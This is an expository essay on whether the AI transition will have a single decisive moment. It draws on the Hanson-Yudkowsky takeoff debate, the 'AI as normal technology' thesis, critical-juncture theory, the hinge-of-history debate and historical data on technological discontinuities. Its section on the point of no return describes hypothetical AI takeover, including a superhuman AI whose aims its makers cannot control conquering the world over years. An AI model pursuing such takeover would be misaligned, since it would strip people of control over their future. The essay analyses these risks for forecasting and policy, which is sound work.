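# The argument that the AI transition has no single decisive moment

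## The claim and the picture it opposes

The artificial intelligence (AI) transition is the period in which AI comes to do much of the work, research and decision-making that people now do. Gradualists think that no single event will decide its outcome, because AI's effects will arrive in many small steps, through adoption, competition and slow institutional change. Their favourite comparison is industrialisation, which changed nearly everything but can't be dated to a particular day. Many other writers expect one event to fix everything after it, and think that people will mostly be unable to steer the transition once that event has happened.

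### One event that settles the future

The oldest part of the picture comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The proviso matters because if nobody has worked out how to control the machine by the time it exists, there may be no second attempt.

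Writers on AI now use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff takes months or less, a slow one many years. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. That definition is loose. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points to a compilation of more than twenty others. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the definitions by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", concerns effects, so nobody can check whether a system meets it by examining the system in a laboratory.

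Companies pursue AGI as an explicit goal, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people have borrowed their idea of that goal from the Manhattan Project. The atomic bomb was a milestone because everyone could see that it had worked and because its use had immediate consequences. It helped end the Second World War quickly and ushered in a new world order. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither an unmistakable arrival nor an immediate upheaval from AGI, though someone who applies the comparison to it would expect both.

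The comparison with the bomb also implies that the first country or company to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate all others if it chooses. If it then made its position permanent, the result would be lock-in, a state in which an arrangement of power or values is very hard to reverse. An example would be a government that no rival or electorate could ever remove.

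People still hold an updated version of this picture. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks it into three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems far above the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he doesn't think they can dismiss the picture. He notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

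### The gradualist reply, from 2008 to 2025

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson began a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

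The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was years ahead of almost everyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should escape the same difficulty.

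Hanson also listed the conditions under which the best competitor pulls far ahead. Gaps widen when earlier wins help a firm to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when firms depend on one another's inputs, share standards or leak information. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this feedback explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. The two mostly agreed about what lets one competitor pull far ahead, but disagreed about whether those conditions hold for AI.

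In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson wrote that dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but growth rates have risen suddenly and sustainably only three times. He concluded that one new factor, AIs that can redesign minds, probably won't cause another such rise. Three cases make a small sample, and a critic could read them as proof that such jumps do occur. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out, Hanson's expectation that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains has held up less well. His point about small insights mostly holds without that expectation.

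The same post traces the gradualist side from Hanson to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who took up the case in 2018. Christiano's main reason is that if someone can build something impressive today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have changed things.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the position its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use, including the reorganisation of work this requires. Each has its own speed limits, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarise the thesis as a long causal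 chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at many points along the chain.

This argument differs from Hanson's. Hanson doubted that runaway invention could happen inside one small group. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt it, but they would expect slow change even if it happened.

### What "normal" means

The word "normal" in the title has misled a fair number of readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A technology can also be normal in their sense if it has effects that nobody foresaw, and they mention AI companions and the cases of "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers. They also don't predict that capabilities will stall. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in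 2025 and interest in the essay surged, they told their new sympathisers that neither one weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the argument.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", rejecting the habit of treating it as something like a separate species that determines its own future. They mean the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. The prescription is to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities.

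Gradualists expect a very large change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will come to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this with the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution, which also illustrates how gradualists think about the size of a change. Annual growth in that period averaged below 3%, as he and Kapoor note in *AGI is not a milestone*, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. At 3% a year, output grows about nineteenfold in a century.

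One weakness of the argument is that its core thesis, that people must use AI before it affects them, doesn't imply that use will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis almost tautological, and hardly anyone would deny it. Their estimate of "decades" depends on a further claim about how fast people, firms and laws can change, and that claim could be false even if the thesis is true.

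### The argument in four premises

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability crosses no special threshold. Systems improve step by step, and no level of ability, including whatever level people decide to call AGI, marks a break in their effects on the world.
2. AI's effects come through diffusion, and diffusion is slow. Firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules.
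3. Competitors stay close enough together that no company or country gains lasting dominance. Knowledge of how to build AI leaks, and rivals catch up.
4. Institutions adapt along the way. People decide how much power to hand to AI systems, and they can correct mistakes as these come to light.

Therefore no single moment settles the outcome.

Each premise supports a different part of the argument. If capability crosses no threshold and diffusion is slow, people have time to respond. But a slow process can still produce a single winner, so the argument also depends on close competition. Time also helps little unless institutions use it, because a society could take many small steps into an arrangement it dislikes and then be unable to leave.

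Narayanan and Kapoor defend all four premises but rely most on diffusion. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, and that a system can't remove those by improving its own design. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research that produces better AI systems. Their opponents expect this to happen. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published two weeks before the normal-technology essay, centres on such a loop, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* put its arrival two to ten years away.

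In the two camps' joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

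The argument concludes that no one moment settles the whole outcome of the AI transition. Readers can easily mistake this for the stronger claim that no moment deserves special attention, and that governments and companies can therefore treat each year of the transition much like any other.

Suppose the transition takes thirty years, and one of those years carries a tenth of all the influence people will ever have over how it ends. The modest conclusion still holds, because nine-tenths of the influence lies in other years, but the strong conclusion is false. That one year matters three times as much as the average year, so it would be a bad one to neglect.

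Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as if they held something close to the strong conclusion. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they say that a company's announcement that it has built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. But that claim is about only one candidate moment. Later in the same essay, they allow that self-improving AI is possible and might have sudden effects even under slow diffusion, and they ask for early warning systems to detect it. In the joint statement, they agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Both recommendations make sense only if some moments matter more than others.

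Williams reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptical side. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not about AI's direction. If he is right, a sceptic who wins the argument has shown that people have more time, but not that all of that time is equally important. The evidence may well support only the first claim.

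### Decades, or a few fast years

Gradualists also disagree about how much change to expect and how soon. The mildest version comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) doubts that AI will match the impact of electricity alone, thinks it unlikely that the world will ever agree at one moment that AGI has arrived, and trusts evolving rules and practices to handle the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect far more change, spread over decades.

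Christiano's gradualism is much faster. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% growth a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be a drastic change for anyone living through it. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

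Hanson's numbers are even more extreme. In a passage that a critic quotes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

*AI 2027* is not a gradualist forecast, but it also expects progress to be continuous, with a dramatic acceleration once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk, its forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI that ranged from 2030 to 2035. Because both camps predict smooth curves of AI capability, such curves can't settle the dispute on their own. The camps disagree about how much time the curve leaves for rivals to catch up and for institutions to respond.

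## What would make a moment decisive

A decisive moment is a short period in which people use up or lose a large share of their remaining influence over a lasting outcome. This definition leaves open how short the period must be, whose influence counts, and how anyone could tell that it was gone. Political scientists faced the same questions when they tried to explain why countries with similar problems ended up with very different governments, and some of their answers also apply to AI.

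### Critical junctures

Political scientists call a decisive moment a "critical juncture". Many scholars of institutions think that a constitution, a party system or a welfare state mostly stays on one course for decades, and that it took this course during a brief period when others were open. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained that most of their colleagues used the idea rather casually. They defined a critical juncture more strictly, as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

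"Short" means short compared with the process that the juncture starts. A decade could count as short if the outcome appears a century later, but not if it appears the following year. "Heightened" means higher than in the years before and after. Choices matter less afterwards because of path dependence, in which early choices start a self-reinforcing process that becomes increasingly hard to reverse.

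A juncture is also critical only for a particular institution. A period that remakes a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. So anyone claiming that the arrival of AGI would be decisive needs to say which outcome it would decide. It might determine which company dominates the software market but make little difference to whether voters can still remove a government.

The main requirement is contingency, meaning that people had a real choice and a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen take their example from the historian Henry Turner, who studied the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was. Hardly more than a dozen people mattered, and he concluded from the documents that they were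 free to decide as they liked. If powerful interests had been dictating their decisions, the outcome would already have been fixed, and little about January 1933 would have been critical.

Many of the candidates for a decisive moment in AI might be tipping points, which Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish from junctures. At a tipping point, a cause that has built up for a long time passes a threshold and the outcome suddenly changes. The change can be dramatic, but the chance to prevent it was spread over the whole build-up.

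Even long afterwards, it can be hard to tell a decisive moment from the result of gradual pressure. Capoccia's handbook chapter *Critical Junctures* discusses Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the country elected its parliament. Some historians see the Act as the result of pressure that had built up continuously. But although people had demanded reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, the demand rose in hard times and fell in prosperous ones, and Thomas Ertman thinks reform came when it did because of decisions a few politicians made between 1827 and 1835. Historians can settle such a dispute only by finding out which options the politicians had and how close they came to choosing differently, and nobody yet has the archives needed to do this for AI.

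Scholars also disagree about what contingency is. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney 2019) requires a critical event to be both causally important and contingent, where "contingent" means that nobody had good reason to expect it. This definition fits AI badly because many people expect AGI, yet its arrival could still leave open who controls it and on what terms. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition works better here because it concerns the options available to decision-makers.

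In a gradualist explanation, as García-Montoya and Mahoney describe it, many small and unexceptional causes push in the same direction until they produce a surprising outcome. They think this explanation competes with a critical-event explanation for each outcome in each case, and that only evidence can decide between them. If they are right, a gradualist about AI has to argue for each outcome separately, since jobs might change gradually while control of the military changes in a month.

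Contingency also means that a juncture need not change anything, which Capoccia and Kelemen admit is counterintuitive. If people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it, the period was just as critical as if they had accepted it. Several European democracies went through crises between the wars and survived, partly because of what their leaders decided. A scholar who studied only the democracies that collapsed could not tell which decisions made the difference.

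Suppose two governments nearly agree on a treaty to limit the training of AI systems, and then one walks away. Charts of AI progress would show nothing unusual for that year, yet that year may have mattered more than any in which the charts jump.

### Measuring how critical a juncture is

Capoccia and Kelemen also wanted a way to compare junctures, since two historians may each have a convincing case for a different one. They use two measures. The "probability jump" combines how much the juncture raised the probability of the outcome with how close to certain the outcome then was. The "temporal leverage" is how long the effects lasted, relative to the length of the juncture. They combine the two like this:

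criticalness = [(P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂)] × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. The divisor is 1 when the outcome has become certain and grows as P₂ falls, so a juncture scores lower if it leaves the outcome in doubt. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps a juncture from scoring highest merely because it happened long ago. Using the lowest probability lets near misses count, because the old arrangement's survival may have become very doubtful before its chances recovered.

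Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision that raises an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years in advance with one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 hours before. They give no exact times. If, for illustration, the early decision takes a month and the outcome follows five years later, its score is about 1.4. If the late decision takes an hour and the outcome follows six hours later, its score is about 0.09. The early decision is then roughly sixteen times as critical, although the late one would probably get more news coverage.

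Such scores shouldn't be taken very seriously, since Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a heuristic and don't want historians to calculate with it. The formula uses the time until the outcome arrives, but for January 1933 they use the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted, which is 144 times the length of the juncture. For AI, it is more useful to measure how long the outcome lasts, because people who worry about lock-in worry about permanence.

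Their second example compares two steps by which the European Union's treaties turned into something like a constitution. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. In 1963 and 1964, the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national laws. The two rulings are landmarks, and the later legal order would have been impossible without their doctrines.

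Capoccia and Kelemen count only Article 177 as a clear juncture. The negotiators could easily have left it out, and once it existed, judges and litigants had their own reasons to keep using it, which strengthened the court year after year. By contrast, the court always wanted more power for European law and had a steady flow of cases, so if it hadn't announced the doctrines in 1963 and 1964, it might well have done so later. The doctrines also weren't secure across the member states until 1979, so the juncture would have to be a rather long one.

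A step can be necessary without being critical. If several companies are a few months apart and all want to build AGI, however one defines it, then the first success resembles the court's rulings, because another company would soon have built it anyway. A choice about how to use the system could still be critical, as Article 177 was.

### The point of no return

Capoccia and Kelemen study outcomes that have already happened. People who want to influence AI need a concept they can apply in advance, and Kokotajlo (2020) proposed one in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, was thinking about career plans. If AI might take over the world within some number of years, a plan that produces results only after that is a bad one. But he argued that the deadline comes before the takeover, at the point of no return, which is the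 day the people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to make it pursue the aims its makers intend, rivals will soon have their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AI systems might need years to conquer the world, but the people who wanted to stop them have already lost. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy, and so many people are making money from them that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risks seriously.

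Only the example of the contained AI requires anything like AGI. In the other two, people lose their influence while AI is still fairly limited, and the economic example is the kind of slow takeoff that gradualists expect. A point of no return therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about climate change. The damage may come long after the last chance to prevent it, so people should pay attention to the time when they can still act.

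One commenter objected that the post treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a dropped ball from hitting the ground depends on what the person below has to stop it with. A falling ball gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. If the only available net can stop a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second, the point of no return comes two seconds after the drop. If the net can stop a ball moving twice as fast, that point comes after four seconds. Because the point of no return depends on the net, it would be odd to use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

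Kokotajlo agreed, and answered that his post had already tied the point to a "we", a group that has some influence now but could lose most of it. The reply seems right, but it implies that AI has no single point of no return. A government that can order data centres to shut down will reach its own much later than a charity that can only publish reports, and a coalition that gains new powers can delay its point of no return. People who claim it is "too late" for AI policy usually don't specify for whom.

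The same commenter thought that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return is when they lose most of what is left.

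Measuring a loss of influence as a share of what a group still has is sensible for planning, since nobody can use influence that has already gone. But it also means that a fall from 2 units to 0.2 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 10. A group with hardly any influence left can still have a point of no return, which may feel momentous to the group but make almost no difference to anyone else, so it helps to know both the share and the amount lost.

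Kokotajlo ends by conceding that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may have already begun. If the loss is steady, no particular day is decisive.

### Four tests

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any proposed decisive moment.

1. Can people observe it when it happens?
2. Does it have prompt effects?
3. Does it hold a large share of the remaining influence over some named outcome?
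4. Is the result hard to reverse?

The first two questions concern what it would be like to live through the moment. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these two when they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The last two come from the definition of a decisive moment, so even a dramatic moment isn't decisive if it fails either of them.

*AGI is not a milestone* calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, because the bomb passed both tests and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to fail both. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI and the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people were thinking of different kinds of work, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product varies enormously between them. They conclude that people can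 only establish in hindsight that a system was AGI.

The argument that the AI transition has no single decisive moment is strong on the question of whether such a moment could be observed. If experts can look at the same system on the same day and disagree about whether it is AGI, then AGI isn't observable in the way an explosion is. The argument that the effects wouldn't follow promptly depends on how fast AI spreads, which is an empirical question.

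But AGI could fail both tests and still be decisive. Article 177 failed them too. According to Capoccia and Kelemen, a low-level German customs official suggested it as an incidental provision, and the governments that signed the treaty didn't foresee what it would do. Its effects took decades to develop. It easily passes the other two tests, at least if the outcome is who has the last word on European law. Kokotajlo's example of the persuasion tools is similar, because nobody would notice a particular day on which public debate became too damaged to recover.

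Narayanan and Kapoor also make two claims that bear on the third test. They distinguish an AI system's capability, which belongs to the system, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can keep limiting that power at any level of capability, so *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the idea of a point after which humanity can no longer stay in control. They also expect rivals to catch up quickly. If both claims are true, AGI probably doesn't hold a large share of the remaining influence. But both are predictions about how people, companies and governments will behave, and they could turn out false even if AGI is exactly as hard to recognise as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

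Observability still matters for policy. Governments can prepare a response to a decisive moment and wait for the signal if everyone can see it. A plan to act "when AGI arrives" is useless if nobody can see the arrival, so people would have to act earlier or keep enough safeguards running all the time. Narayanan and Kapoor use the argument that AGI is unobservable to calm people down about AGI, but the same argument would be rather alarming if AGI passed the third and fourth tests.

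### Two ways to lose the same influence

The third test is easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over how the AI transition ends and have 20 left ten years later. On a steady path, they lose 8 points every year. On a sudden path, they lose 60 points in the sixth year and the other 20 evenly over the remaining nine years.

| | Steady path | Sudden path |
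|---|---|---|
| Influence at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After five years | 60 | 89 |
| After six years | 52 | 29 |
| After ten years | 20 | 20 |
| Largest share of remaining influence lost in any one year | 28.6% | 67.5% |

The total loss is 80 points on both paths, but only the sudden path has a decisive year.

On the steady path, a constant loss takes a growing share of the influence that people have left. In the first year, losing 8 points takes 8% of it. People start the tenth year with 28 points, so the same loss takes nearly 29%. The share rises gradually, from 18% in year eight to 22% in year nine, and no year stands out from its neighbours as a critical juncture must. Someone who joined the effort in year ten could still easily think that the year was exceptional.

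The two paths call for different behaviour. On the steady path, each year of delay loses 8 points, so the case for acting is about equally strong every year. On the sudden path, delay loses little for five years and then a great deal. A government that believes it is on the steady path might put off a decision for all of year six, expecting to lose 8 points, and lose 60 if it is wrong. The opposite mistake also does harm, because people who save all their effort for a decisive year that never comes will lose most of their influence while they wait.

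Whether a path has a decisive period also depends on how long that period is allowed to be. On the steady path, the whole decade accounts for 80% of the influence. If the result then lasts for a thousand years, the decade easily meets Capoccia and Kelemen's requirement that a juncture be short compared with what follows. Scholars have applied the term "critical juncture" to periods of this length, including in a well-known study of Latin America whose junctures last nine to twenty-three years. Capoccia and Kelemen are wary of long junctures because the usual constraints on people's choices tend to return. But a gradualist can consistently believe that the AI transition as a whole is a critical juncture and that no single year within it is.

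### The hinge of history

Philosophers have debated a much larger version of this question. Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because people now have unprecedented powers and might either destroy themselves or go on to settle the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that this claim is quite unlikely to be true, at least when made precise.

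MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. The measure depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. The customs official behind Article 177 was in a similar position on a smaller scale. The hinge claim, as MacAskill states it, is that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

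MacAskill's main argument is that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it's still one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim that we are among them is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments for the claim are informal and concern events that haven't happened yet, and he doubts that they provide much stronger evidence.

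He also suspects bias, since people tend to notice what is happening around them. One of his examples is Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who urged the ruler to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si may have been right that the moment was decisive for who would rule the country, even though his claim is a poor one about all of history.

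MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 still believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more for the distant future by leaving money to people today than by spending it then. If knowledge keeps growing, people today should expect their successors to be more influential than they are.

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the world economy can't keep growing at anything like its current rate. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to think they are alive now.

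Ord replied that early people deserve a higher starting probability of being the most influential. By MacAskill's account, Ord proposed replacing the random draw with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown chance. MacAskill objected that the result depends heavily on which group of people one counts, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people were very probably already dead. He thinks that any advantage of living early should come from evidence and not from the starting assumption. He accepts that earlier people can affect more of the future, but calls the effect small because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person.

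Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, also reaches a much higher starting probability, but for a different reason. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. Parfit thought the present was a hinge precisely because humanity might not survive, and that possibility changes the calculation. Suppose a group is equally likely to have 10 members or a million. Your chance of being its funniest member is about one in 20, because half the time the group is small and your chance is one in 10. Using the average group size of about 500,000 would wrongly put your chance at one in 500,000. For the same reason, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

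This correction is very large, but it doesn't make the hinge claim likely. Mogensen's example implies a probability of at least about one in 77,000. Raising that to one in ten would still take evidence that multiplies the odds by roughly 8,600, and MacAskill mentions that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Mogensen shows that MacAskill hasn't refuted the claim, but also says that the debate first needs clearer concepts. For instance, he finds that MacAskill never properly separates spending from investing. If the returns to both have risen equally fast, the upward trend in influence is no reason to wait.

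The debate bears only indirectly on single events in the AI transition, because it compares lifetimes and centuries with the entire human future. A century could be the hinge of history even if all hundred of its years were equally important. But the debate does count against the most sweeping claims about AI, as MacAskill himself concludes. If the first superintelligence would determine how people or machines use the whole accessible universe, whoever is around to shape it would be among the most influential people ever, and the low starting probability fully applies to that claim.

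Most of the moments that governments have to worry about matter on a much smaller scale than the history of the galaxy. A decision could settle who controls the most capable AI systems for the next fifty years and still be a minor event on that larger scale. The base rates for such a decision are also quite different. If the transition takes thirty years, one of those years has to be the most influential, or tie for it, so the chance that it is any given year is one in thirty before looking at any evidence, and ordinary evidence can overcome those odds.

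## Whether AI capability advances in a jump

The argument's first premise is that AI systems improve step by step, with no sudden jump at any level of ability. A large jump would also weaken the other premises, because rivals would have further to go to catch up with the leading system and governments would have less warning. Nobody can observe the AI transition in advance, but many older technologies have records long enough to show how often progress jumps.

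### Measuring jumps in years

The main attempt to count such jumps is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the past trend, and measures it by how many years ahead of that trend the progress is. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

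Discontinuities of at least 100 years count as large, and those between 10 and 100 years as moderate. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged by eye that the past trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

Researchers at AI Impacts began with inventions that people thought of as sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for a measure with historical data for each. Then they extrapolated the past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and compared every new data point with it. Of the 38 trends they examined, 12 (32%) contained at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound because the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to jump.

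Ten events caused all of these discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that sudden jumps in progress are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. An older AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, calls the base rate "extremely low", but the group had verified only about five cases at the time. Gradualists who cite the older page should probably use the newer numbers, which support their view slightly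 less.

The size of a jump is also a poor guide to its importance, so a chart of technical progress is an unreliable way to find decisive moments. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which Grace counts as roughly 400 years of progress on the usual assumptions. It never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. The printing press caused no jump that clearly stood out from those in nearby centuries, but afterwards the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

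### How small steps produce a jump

Several of the ten jumps came from technologies that had been improving gradually. When the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, their plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later. Planes then got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. In 1919 one did, about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of small improvements in speed showed up in the record all at once.

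The intercontinental missile had a similar history. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump in speed. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, since people can watch the components of a dangerous ability before the whole ability appears, provided they know which components to watch.

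Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The new superconductor of 1987 brought a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, after which the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would matter mainly because faster progress would be likely to follow.

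### The bomb and the Industrial Revolution

People who expect a jump usually compare AI with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or more than 3,000 years if that trend had a different shape.

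Early atomic bombs did not make explosive energy cheaper, however. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost around $10,400 in 1920, whereas the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 after spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. The jump was enormous in the measure that mattered for destroying a city with one plane, but there may have been no jump in explosive energy per dollar, which is also a reasonable measure.

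*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons mixes up two events. The first, which writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind, is the start of a chain reaction. When someone adds uranium to a pile, little happens until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than anybody can act. The second is the jump in explosive power. Conventional explosives also work by chain reactions, but nobody thinks of TNT as a break in history. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no energy source in between was available to use first. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to that gap.

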